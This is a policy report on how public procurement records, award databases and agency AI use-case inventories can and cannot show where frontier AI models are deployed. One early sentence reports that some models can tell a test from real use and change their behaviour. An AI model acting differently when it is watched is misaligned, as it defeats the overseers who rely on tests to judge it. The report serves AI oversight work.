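# Public procurement records as a way to oversee frontier AI deployment

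## What procurement records are and what an overseer wants from them

Public procurement is the process by which governments buy goods and services from private suppliers. US federal agencies mostly buy under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which requires officials to record what they buy, from whom and at what price. Procurement records are the resulting documents and database entries, including notices, contracts, orders, invoices and audit files. They exist to keep spending honest and competition open. As agencies buy more AI, researchers and campaigners have also begun to read these records to find out where powerful AI systems are in use and on what terms.

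This report focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a letter, write software or summarise a drone's video feed, where older systems did a single job. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) uses "frontier AI models" as another name for advanced general-purpose models. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, so lawmakers who need a fixed line have sometimes drawn it by the amount of computation used in training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two examples: the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a US framework for controlling AI exports set its line at 10^26. Purchasing officers buy products by name, though, so the looser definition is more useful for reading their records.

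### Why outsiders want to know

Tests before release do not settle how a model will behave afterwards. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. If test behaviour is an uncertain guide, someone has to examine how models behave in real use, which requires knowing where they are deployed.

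The risk also depends heavily on what a model is used for. Civilian agencies can use OpenAI's models as office chatbots. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a winning Pentagon contest entry that would use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. The developer is the same in both cases, so an overseer can learn almost nothing about the danger from its name. Toh and Ayoub, who write for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complain that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress and the public.

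Overseers have good reason to look at purchases because the government rarely builds these systems alone. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford figures in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop about 63 percent of the roughly 1,600 AI uses reported in 2025 for which agencies gave development details.

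The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs government-wide purchasing and negotiates deals that other agencies can use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. A prime contractor is the company that signs the contract with the government, and it may use other firms' products to do the work. A reseller sells other firms' products to agencies. Neither has to be the company that made the model. For example, Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department got access to Anthropic's model Claude through a contract with Palantir, a data analytics company, and used it in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela.

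### One purchase from start to finish

A benefits agency might want a chatbot to help its call-centre staff find rules and draft replies. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes the basic steps for buying one. Staff work out what the agency needs, post a solicitation on the website SAM.gov, and evaluate companies' offers.

The detailed rules are changing. After an executive order in April 2025, the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, published shorter model text, and agencies adopted it as a formal departure from the old version. In June 2026 the Council began proposing permanent rules (National Law Review, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2026). GSA already instructs its purchasing staff to follow the new text on public notices instead of the codified text.

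The first procurement records are internal documents about what the agency needs. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to convene a team with varied expertise, list the likely risks and judge early whether the system will serve a high-impact use, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. The purchase request and planning documents go into the contract file, which agency staff and auditors can read but the public cannot look up. Sometimes an agency unintentionally skips this planning. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a customer-service chatbot with it. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA's requirements had not called for one.

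**Solicitation.** The agency posts its request publicly on SAM.gov. Part 5 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* requires the posting to describe the product or service, name a contact, and provide the specifications or explain how to get them. OMB also requires agencies to disclose in the posting, when practicable, whether they plan a high-impact use. Of the notices that the FAR makes public, this one comes closest to describing what the agency intends to do, but it describes only a plan, and the agency may not yet know which model it will get. An agency can withhold the notice if it cannot be worded without compromising national security.

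To award a contract, the agency compares offers, tests the products where it can, signs the contract and files it. Within three business days, the contracting officer must also complete an award record, the entry in a public federal database that describes a contract, an order or a change to either. Part 4 of the *FAR Overhaul* sets that deadline and exempts any purchase whose required data would be classified. For some contracts above $25,000, the officer also posts an award notice on SAM.gov that gives a description, the contracting office, the contractor, the amount and the date. Agencies must also publicly announce awards above $5.5 million. These announcements often give more detail, but the National Law Review reports that the FAR Council has proposed making them optional.

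A contract identifier, or PIID, links these papers. It is a string of 13 to 17 characters that encodes the purchasing office, the fiscal year and the type of document, and the same string must appear in every related procurement action. An outsider who has the PIID can match a contract to its award record.

An agency that has signed an indefinite-delivery contract, which sets terms but leaves quantities for later, can then place an order under it, for example for 1,200 licences. An agency can also skip its own competition and order from the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of preapproved vendors that GSA maintains. Either way, the order gets its own identifier and award record. But Part 5 of the *FAR Overhaul* exempts orders under such contracts from the advance notice, the posted solicitation and the award notice, so the public may see little beyond the award record.

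**Modification.** A year later, the agency adds licences. The contracting officer issues a numbered modification and must report it, whatever its value, if it changes data already in the database. Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO studied closely were for services, in which the vendor supplies AI capabilities on a continuing basis, and commercial developers update those capabilities all the time. If the vendor replaces the model behind the chatbot without changing the price or terms, nothing in the award record changes.

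Before the chatbot goes live, an agency official must sign an authorization to operate, which is a security approval. Once staff are using it, the records are divided among several offices. *4.803 Contents of contract files* (2026), a section of the codified FAR, lists what each office normally keeps. The contracting office has the signed contract and modifications, the office that administers the contract has quality assurance records, and the paying office has the invoices. The public cannot browse any of these files. A civilian agency also lists its uses of AI in a yearly use-case inventory, most of which is public. One contract can support many uses, so entries in the inventory do not correspond one-to-one with contracts in the award database.

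At closeout, when the work has ended and the last invoice has arrived, the contracting officer signs a completion statement. Part 4 of the *FAR Overhaul* prescribes twelve items for the statement, including the last modification number, any excess funds and a declaration that the required administrative steps are complete. None of them covers how well the product worked. The agency must keep the contract and related records for six years after final payment.

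Some purchases bypass this process entirely. Certain agencies, especially the Defense Department, can use other transaction agreements, which are legally binding but exempt from most procurement rules.

### Records and conditions

Procurement helps an overseer in two ways. It creates records, which let someone find out that a purchase happened and perhaps what it was for. It also sets conditions that the vendor must meet to get paid, which gives leverage over what the vendor does.

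OMB's memorandum is mostly about contract conditions. Contracts within its scope must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, using test data that the vendor cannot see. They must also permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and asks agencies to consider, where relevant, requiring notice of new AI features. The memorandum does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, or AI for national security systems, a legally defined class of military and intelligence computer systems.

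An award record can be accurate even when the contract gives the buyer little control over the product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters and was short of time, so it used an existing contract. Officials told GAO that this limited the AI terms they could include, and that they could not require the vendor to do post-award testing to improve the planning features. Conversely, a contract can contain a strict clause that no outsider ever reads, so the public has to trust that the clause exists and is enforced.

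Contract conditions that produce records are probably the most valuable kind for oversight. If a contract requires a vendor to hand over detailed test results, the agency gains a document it would not otherwise have. OMB says contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing a vendor's testing methods and results "internally", but this does not guarantee access for Congress or the public.

### The seven questions

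Part 5 of the FAR gives three reasons for posting notices: to increase competition, broaden industry participation, and inform small businesses. Someone concerned with the safety of a deployment needs different facts, which are the answers to seven questions. Full answers for the imagined chatbot might look like this.

| Question | A full answer for the call-centre chatbot |
|---|---|
| Which model and version? | Version 4.1 of a named company's model since 2 March; version 4.0 before that. A reseller holds the contract. |
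| Who uses it, and how widely? | 1,200 call-centre staff in three offices, about 9,000 queries a day. The public has no direct access. |
| For what tasks? | Finding passages in the benefit rules and drafting replies. A member of staff checks and sends each reply. |
| With what access? | It can read the rulebook and the open case file. It cannot change a file, send a message or reach the internet. |
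| Under what limits? | The contract bars the vendor from training on agency data. Agency policy forbids staff to use the chatbot to decide who qualifies for a benefit. |
| Tested how? | In January agency staff ran 600 past queries that the vendor had never seen; 4 percent of the answers misquoted a rule. They repeated the test on version 4.1. |
| What has gone wrong? | In April the chatbot cited a repealed income limit in 37 replies. The agency corrected the letters and went back to version 4.0 for nine days. |

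The answers depend on one another. The January test is weak evidence about version 4.1, so the agency had to repeat it, and an overseer needs to know the version as well as the product name. The consequences of a mistake depend on the system's access and scale. A careful clerk can catch a wrong income limit in a draft, but the same error could stop somebody's payments if the system has permission to edit case files. Price, which procurement officials record carefully, is not among the seven, although it can be a rough clue to scale.

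A record's value for oversight therefore depends on who can use it and which of these questions they can answer from it. The public has the notices, the award database and the inventories, plus whatever federal records it can obtain through requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Congress can send its auditor, GAO. For its 2026 study, GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI acquisitions, and it used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose the military ones. If a contract contains one of the standard audit clauses, GAO can also call for the contractor's own records, generally for three years after final payment.

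The agency should be the best informed of the three because it holds the files, but it may not be. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor the proprietary systems it buys. In the easier case of the call-centre chatbot, the January test results would be in the agency's files. Congress could get them through a GAO request. A caller who got one of the 37 wrong letters would have to file a FOIA request and hope that no exemption applied.

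## What contract award data show about AI purchases

The chatbot's award record is public, so the caller could see it without a FOIA request. When the contracting officer places an order, the agency's contract-writing software sends the details to a central database, the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). SAM.gov became the only official place to search for contracts when the old search tool closed on February 24, 2026, according to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026). Anyone who signs up for an account can search there by keyword, agency or company name, according to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) explains that USAspending.gov, a separate public site that also covers grants and loans, takes its prime contract data from FPDS.

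Contract award data leave out some purchases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.606 Reporting Data* (2026) requires agencies to report contracts and orders above the micro-purchase threshold, a dollar limit below which staff can buy things with little formality. It excludes classified purchases and any that another legal authority bars from being reported, for example because reporting them would compromise national security.

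Defense purchases appear late in the public data. GSA's bulk-download guide, *Contract Awards API*, describes a 90-day delay for contracts that the Defense Department both funds and awards, during which only the department's own users can see them. Such an order signed on March 1 would become public around May 30.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* excludes other transaction agreements from its definition of a contract action, so its reporting requirement does not cover them, but GSA's guide lists them among the records it supplies. Poulson writes in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a researcher who checks only USAspending will miss them. His example is the Army's deal with Microsoft for augmented reality goggles, which has a ceiling of $22 billion.

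### What one record contains

Suppose the benefits agency bought its 1,200 chatbot licences from a reseller for one year, with options to renew for two more, at $191 per user per year. The government had previously contracted to pay that price for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The main fields of the award record would look roughly like this.

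| Field | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Contract identifier | The order's own code, plus the code of the parent contract |
| Buyer | The contracting office and the office that supplies the money |
| Contractor | The reseller's legal name and its ultimate parent company |
| Dates | Signature, start, current end date, last possible end date |
| Money | $229,200 obligated; $687,600 if the agency uses both options |
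| Product or service code | DE10, which covers help desks and office software as a service |
| Industry code | A code for a type of business, such as software publishing |
| Competition | How the agency competed the order and how many offers it received |
| Description | "Enterprise software licences" |

The government has committed $229,200 so far (the obligated value) and can spend up to $687,600 under the contract (the ceiling value).

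GSA's list of fields has none for an AI model or its developer, though it has fields for country of origin, labour standards and links to emergencies such as Hurricane Irma. GSA's *Federal Procurement Data System Product and Service Codes (PSC) Manual* (2025) describes a drop-down list that lets contracting officers mark a purchase as energy efficient or biobased. That list exists because statutes and an executive order require reports on green purchasing. No comparable rule requires a report on AI models, so a record identifies the model only if an official types its name into the description.

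### Searching for AI without an AI field

The two classification codes in federal contract records do little to identify AI purchases, so anyone totalling federal AI spending has to guess which records to include. GSA's manual has no AI code among its IT services. Under the manual, officials pick one code for the whole purchase, based on whatever makes up most of it. In its example, a contract for $1,000 of lumber and $500 of pipe is coded as lumber. A payroll system containing a language model would presumably be coded as business software. The industry code comes from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which sorts businesses, not products. *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that key technologies often cut across these industries.

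Analysts therefore search the text, and their totals depend heavily on the search terms. Bloomberg Government added up every transaction with any of more than 100 AI terms in its title or description and got $1.8 billion for fiscal 2020 alone, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). CSET counted only contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning and found 806, worth $536 million since 2005. The narrow search found less than a third as much money over some eighteen years as the broad one found in one. Deltek, which sells market research to contractors, puts obligations for fiscal 2022 through 2024 at $5.6 billion in its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*.

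Keyword searches also produce both false positives and false negatives. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* warns that vendors may add AI terms to products with only a small AI component, and *Measurement in AI Policy* warns that agencies may rebrand existing programmes. CSET thinks its figure is probably too low because it misses analytic services that use AI as one component. The building-maintenance software that came to GSA with an unrequested chatbot would also be hard to find with a keyword search.

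Some of the best evidence on how well keyword searches find AI spending comes from grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) searched federal grant announcements, called notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), for AI terms and got 633 results. Manual review found that only 407 were related to AI, so about a third were irrelevant. The study also found that some full announcements mentioned AI when the official summaries and linked spending records did not. Contract descriptions are probably no better, since a search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" would miss an order for "ChatGPT Enterprise licences".

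The move to SAM.gov has made this kind of work slightly harder because GSA dropped the option of searching the description field by itself in bulk downloads, although a general text search remains. GAO, which has far better access than any outside researcher, did not start from award data when it chose AI purchases for its 2026 study. For civilian agencies, it began with use-case inventories and news reports, then asked officials whether each use involved a contract.

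### The Brookings totals

The most recent published total comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The paper uses records from the data company Leadership Connect and counts every new contract from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. It found 1,743 contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated and a combined ceiling of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department had 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9 percent of the ceiling value. All other agencies together had a ceiling of about $1.1 billion.

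The government had committed $7.2 billion of the $91.8 billion that these contracts allow, or 7.8 percent. It does not owe the rest and has not budgeted it. A high ceiling lets an agency order more if its needs grow, without negotiating a new contract, but the agency may never order anything close to that amount.

A contract's ceiling can be a poor guide to spending. The previous edition of the study, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), found 226 new contracts with ceilings of $15 million and 25 with ceilings of $30 million. None of them had any money obligated, yet their ceilings add up to about $4.1 billion of that year's $4.6 billion total. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set the ceilings at the largest value they had authority to sign.

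The search method may also partly explain the low ratio. For an indefinite-delivery contract, the ceiling is recorded under the parent contract, but most of the money is recorded under individual orders. A keyword search could find a parent contract for "AI services" and miss an order under it for "analyst support, year two". Denford and colleagues report that contracts priced order by order make up most of the ceiling value, but they do not say whether they traced those contracts to their orders.

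The growth figures need correcting. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a follow-up article from June (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), reports that obligations rose 966 percent, from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. A rise from $355 million to $7.2 billion would be 1,928 percent. The 966 percent figure fits a base of $675 million, which appears in both the 2024 and May 2026 studies and in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the same three researchers' article for IBM. The $355 million was the ceiling value of the contracts in their first batch.

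Even the 966 percent figure overstates the pace of growth, because the batches cover different lengths of time. The newest covers about 30 months, while the one before it covers 20 months according to the 2026 study and 12 according to the 2024 study. Measured per month, obligations grew roughly fourfold to sevenfold, rather than almost elevenfold. The June article's contract counts have a similar flaw, because its 961 contracts for 2024 combine the first two batches, while its 1,743 for 2026 come from the latest batch alone.

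There are smaller problems too:

- The May study attributes 98 percent of spending to two industry groups, professional services and information. The dollar amounts it gives for them are identical to those in the 2024 report, and come to only $383 million in obligations.
- In the first batch, the company with the most contracts was called AI Solutions, and the one with the highest potential value was AI Signal Research. A search for "AI" could pick up such firms because of their names, whatever they were selling.
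- Many early records were incomplete. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the first study in the series, began with 663 contracts, of which 159 had no dollar value. The later reports put that batch at 472 contracts without explaining the change.

Despite these caveats, it is probably still true that recorded spending has grown quickly and that most of it is military. But the Defense Department's 98.9 percent share is based on maximum contract values, and its share of the number of contracts is 76 percent. Part of the gap between military and civilian spending may also come from how civilian agencies now get their chatbots.

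### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) describes the offer as a year's access for the entire executive branch workforce, including the company's leading frontier models. For the benefits agency, 1,200 licences that cost $229,200 at the old price would cost $1. The price would be the same for 12 licences or 120,000, so under this deal it no longer gave even a rough indication of scale.

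The order may not appear in the database either. Agencies have to report orders above the micro-purchase threshold, and a $1 order is thousands of dollars below it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets agencies report smaller transactions voluntarily, but only with written approval from the office that runs the database. As written, the rule would let an agency give a frontier model to its whole staff without filing an award record, though some agencies may have filed one anyway. GSA's catalogue contract with the seller should have a record, because the rule covers such contracts, but that record alone would not show which agencies had placed orders.

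By September 2026, GSA was crediting its AI agreements with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saving about $1.4 billion. The savings estimate depends on assumptions about what agencies would otherwise have paid. But if it is roughly right, the savings alone exceed the $1.1 billion ceiling on all civilian AI contracts in the Brookings data. Anyone who used those data to judge where frontier models are in use would badly underestimate civilian use.

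The dollar price was temporary. GSA's next agreement with OpenAI, due to start on October 1, 2026, charges agencies by use at a 50 percent discount, with no platform fee or minimum order. Spending should therefore rise with use again, and more orders should cross the reporting threshold. Spending will still be only a rough measure of use, because a given sum buys twice as much as it would at the list price, and because agencies can also order through resellers and cloud marketplaces, where the charge might be one line in a much larger bill.

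### Resellers and integrators

An award record names the company that signed the contract. When that company is a reseller, or an integrator that builds systems from other firms' products, the developer's name can be missing from the record. CSET gives the example of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which any contractor can use to fulfil a contract and which also gives customers access to OpenAI's models. CSET found 827 contracts that mention Azure in the title or description. Such a mention shows that the agency was buying something related to Microsoft's cloud, but not that anyone there used an OpenAI model. A search for "OpenAI" would miss the contract unless the record also included that name.

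Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate federal AI contracts by value. None of them develops frontier models. The Defense Department's use of Claude through Palantir is the best-known case of an agency getting a frontier model through such a firm. Direct deals with developers are easier to spot. For example, Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported the 2025 Pentagon agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

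Subcontract data could fill part of the gap. GSA's *Acquisition Subaward Reporting API* gives the public access to reported subcontracts and includes a key linking each one to its prime contract. If an integrator hired a developer to work on a particular job, a researcher might find the developer in this data. But an integrator that licenses a model for use across its whole business may not consider the licence a subcontract on any single job, in which case the licence would not appear.

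Award records occasionally omit even the prime contractor's identity. The Defense Department's *PGI 204.606 Reporting data* allows officials, in rare circumstances, to report an award under a generic identifier instead of the vendor's own.

### The deleted Maven records

Agencies can also remove records that have been public for years. Poulson, an independent journalist, had written about two ECS Federal contracts related to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone and satellite imagery with AI. Three years later, he reported that their records had disappeared from the public database. One was a $142 million surveillance contract codenamed "Pavement". The other, worth $52.25 million, involved gathering open-source and commercially available data on an Army network. Together they were worth about $194 million, more than a third of the total CSET found for all federal AI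 contracts since 2005.

Ten days after Poulson asked for comment, a defense official cited two provisions of the FAR. One lists the purchases that agencies do not report and includes the exclusions for classified data and national security. The other concerns agencies exempt from the FAR, such as the CIA. The Pentagon would not tell Poulson which exempt agency it meant, or whether the national security exclusions were the relevant ones.

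This justification is weak. Both provisions cover what agencies report, and neither sets out a procedure for withdrawing a record later. There may have been a good reason to remove these two records, since a harmless-looking entry can become sensitive as a programme changes, but an outsider cannot tell from the official reply. The account rests on Poulson's own reporting, but he published the contract identifiers, W911QX20C0019 and W911QX19F0086. Tech Inquiry, a group that archives such data, kept copies, without which the identifiers could not be used to find the records.

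Deletions have become harder to notice since then. According to the FPDS help pages, the old website had a public feed of deleted records that didn't require an account. GSA's replacement requires an account and a personal access key, limits ordinary members of the public to ten requests a day, and returns only contracts deleted within the last six months. Anyone who wants to catch future deletions has to check at least every six months, or keep a full copy of the database and compare it with the current version.

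### Possible repairs

The most obvious fix is to add a product code for AI. There is no technical obstacle, since GSA's manual describes the IT codes as flexible enough to accommodate emerging technologies, and GSA introduced 40 new ones in 2020. An AI industry code would take longer because governments revise the industry classification system only every five years. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024) invited proposals for the 2027 edition in December 2024.

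A product code for AI would work well for a chatbot subscription and would spare analysts some of the guesswork of keyword searches. It would be much less useful for a model inside a larger system, because each award gets only one code, and that code would describe the system. Federal News Network's *What is the government buying?* argues that the codes are often inadequate for purchases of any kind, and that the government should eventually rethink the whole scheme.

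A separate AI field would be better. The green-purchasing list is a partial precedent, since it lets an official code a purchase as a refrigerator and also mark it as energy efficient. Similarly, an official could code a purchase as business software and enter the AI developer and model in the new field. These entries would need checking because, according to the manual, nothing in the database stops an official from marking tableware as energy efficient. The official would also have to know which model the product uses and update the entry when the vendor changes models.

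The government would have to require a record for every AI order, whatever its price, to cover orders that agencies never have to report, because adding a new field to existing records would not capture them. It already has a similar rule for modifications that change earlier data. For deleted records, the database could keep a stub with the contract identifier, the date of removal and the legal ground for it, so that the public would at least know that a record had existed.

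## What agencies must report in AI use-case inventories

Award records contain little information about how buyers use AI. For the benefits agency's chatbot, the agency's yearly use-case inventory is the public record most likely to mention the call centre.

### Where the requirement comes from

President Trump created the inventories in December 2020 through Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020). The order required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI every year, except classified or sensitive ones, and to publish the list within 120 days of finishing it. Agencies also had to check existing systems against principles such as accuracy and traceability, and fix or retire any that did not meet them. The order did not cover defense and intelligence, research and development, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

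Congress wrote the inventories into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The Act's inventory provision, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, directs OMB to require every agency except the Defense Department to keep an inventory, share it with other agencies and publish it. The requirement had to start within 60 days of enactment and lasts five years, so it expires by about February 2028 unless Congress renews it. After that, the inventories would depend on the executive order and OMB's rules, which a president can withdraw without Congress's approval.

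The Biden administration expanded the reporting through OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), which gave agencies a long list of questions and required them to post their answers as machine-readable files. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but as Brookings notes, his OMB kept many of the structures built under it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, kept the annual inventory and left the details to separate instructions. Those instructions, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), now determine what an entry contains.

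### A use, not a model

Each entry describes a use case, meaning a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work, make decisions or serve the public. Vought defines "AI model" separately, as the component of an information system that turns inputs into outputs, but agencies don't have to inventory models.

Listing AI by use case helps readers who are concerned about particular decisions, but it works badly for tracking a frontier model. Suppose a benefits agency licenses one model for call-centre staff to draft replies, programmers to write code, and investigators to flag suspicious claims. The inventory does not have to show that these three uses share a model. If the vendor announced a serious flaw in version 4.1, a reader could not work out which uses the flaw affected.

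The number of entries is also a poor measure of how widely a model is used. One entry can cover five people or fifty thousand, and an agency may add a hundred entries without buying anything new. The officials who compile the inventory may not know all the uses. FedScoop, a government technology news site, notes in *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* that agencies have been giving chatbots directly to employees, who may find their own uses for them.

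### The 2025 questions

OMB's 2025 list has 23 fields that could apply to any use, though an agency may not have to fill in all of them for an early or low-risk one. They fall into five rough groups:

- **Identification:** an ID, the name of the use, the agency and bureau, a contact address, and whether to withhold the entry from the public.
- **Status:** whether the use is in pre-deployment, in a pilot, deployed or retired, when it started operating, and whether it is high-impact.
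- **Purpose:** the topic, the type of AI, the problem it should solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs.
- **Origin:** whether the agency bought the system from a vendor, had it built under contract or built it in-house, with the vendor's name where there is one. This group also covers the security approval and any custom code.
- **Data:** what data went into training or evaluating the model, whether the use involves personal information, and which demographic variables the model uses.

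For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies answer nine more questions. Seven are multiple-choice questions about whether the agency has tested the system before deployment, completed an impact assessment, had an independent review, set up monitoring, trained the operators, and provided a fail-safe and an appeal process. The other two cover potential impacts and consultation with users and the public.

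The table compares these fields with the seven questions, assuming that the benefits agency lists its chatbot separately and classifies it as an ordinary use.

| Question | Closest fields in 2025 | What the chatbot's entry could tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version? | Vendor's name; type of AI | The developer's or reseller's name and a broad label |
| Who uses it, and how widely? | Agency and bureau | Which bureau runs the call centre, but not that 1,200 staff use the chatbot |
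| For what tasks? | Problem, benefits, outputs | A fair description in plain language |
| With what access? | Personal information; security approval | That it handles personal data, but not that it can read case files and cannot change them |
| Under what limits? | None for ordinary uses | Nothing |
| Tested how? | Data used to evaluate the model | Perhaps that staff used 600 past queries, but no error rate |
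| What has gone wrong? | None | Nothing |

The inventory is clearly better than award data for showing what tasks agencies use AI for. It still doesn't reliably identify the model, because officials can enter "version 4.1" in a free-text box but don't have to. OMB didn't require a model name in 2024 either. For the riskier uses that year, it did ask agencies whether the AI could carry out a decision or action with significant effects without direct human involvement. OMB dropped that question in 2025, although it was the closest either year's list came to covering what a system has permission to do.

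Agencies often have to know much more than they report. For a high-impact use, Vought requires an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data, the expected benefit, the possible harms and when the agency will reassess the system, including after a significant modification. The assessment must also include an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. In the inventory, the agency only has to report whether it has completed the assessment. A "yes" is still useful, because outsiders then know there is a document to request. For incidents, the agency has to report whether it has a process for spotting problems but not what the process found, so the 37 letters with the wrong income limit would not appear in the inventory.

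### Which uses count as high-impact

Vought defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and sensitive government information. A use can still be high-impact even if a human checks the output.

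The memorandum also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding whether someone still qualifies for benefits, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who gives the explanation to OMB on request.

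The presumption that a listed use is high-impact applies only when the AI is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can avoid it by arguing that staff rely mainly on something else. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put 110 uses in a new category for uses presumed high-impact but found not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave this reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis when a person and a system both contribute to a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

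For example, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The memorandum's wording allows that reading, even though hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. But if busy recruiters usually follow the AI's assessment, there is little practical difference between "support" and "principal basis", and an inventory entry won't show whether they do. Friedler's test seems better for deciding what agencies should disclose, although it would cover many more uses and so create more work for agencies.

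The benefits agency would probably decide that its chatbot is not high-impact, since staff check every reply and are not allowed to use it to decide who qualifies. It would then skip all nine risk questions. This decision could well be correct under the rules, even though a caller who is told the wrong income limit might never apply.

### Contract numbers and vendor names

In 2024, OMB asked agencies for the contract identifier (PIID) of any system developed under contract. Martorana (2025), then federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* that the government had expanded the inventory to link uses to specific contracts and solicitations. For the 2025 inventory, OMB replaced the question about identifiers with one asking for the vendor's name, as FedScoop found when it compared the two years' questions.

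With the identifier, an analyst can join the inventory to the award data on a single column. For an award described only as "Enterprise software licences", the inventory would show what the licences are for, and the award data would supply the price, dates and modification history. Several uses under one contract would have the same identifier.

A vendor's name is a much worse key for finding the award record. If the benefits agency enters the developer's name, a search of the award data finds nothing, because the award record names the reseller. If it enters the reseller's name, the search returns everything the agency ever bought from that reseller, perhaps including unrelated goods such as printers. Company names are also spelled in different ways, and large contractors have many contracts with the same agency. An analyst could narrow the matches by date and bureau, but would often have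 to guess which contract is the right one.

The new question is useful because a developer's name in the inventory may be the only public sign that an agency uses that company's model. The old question covered systems "developed" under contract, so an agency might reasonably have left it blank for a chatbot bought off the shelf, and a $1 order might have no award record to match. Because the developer's name and the contract identifier serve different purposes, OMB could ask for both. This would add little work, since the contracting office already has the identifier on file.

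### Uses that agencies can report by category

Many everyday uses of AI never get their own entry. OMB considers it impracticable for agencies to describe every instance of AI in off-the-shelf products, so in 2025 it listed twenty common uses that agencies can declare by category. In this consolidated reporting, an agency certifies that it uses AI for tasks such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings, sorting email or generating code. It can report a use once even if many offices share it. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated ones.

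These categories cover much of what people do with a chatbot. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common agency uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. The last four closely match categories on OMB's list. The guidance also says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, so agencies may not have to keep the prompts and answers either. For some uses of frontier models, the public may see little more than the declared category.

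The agency might also report the call-centre chatbot there. Two of the categories, searching for agency information with a knowledge retrieval system and generating first drafts of communication materials, together describe it quite well. If the agency did this, the only row of the earlier table with a decent answer would contain just two stock phrases.

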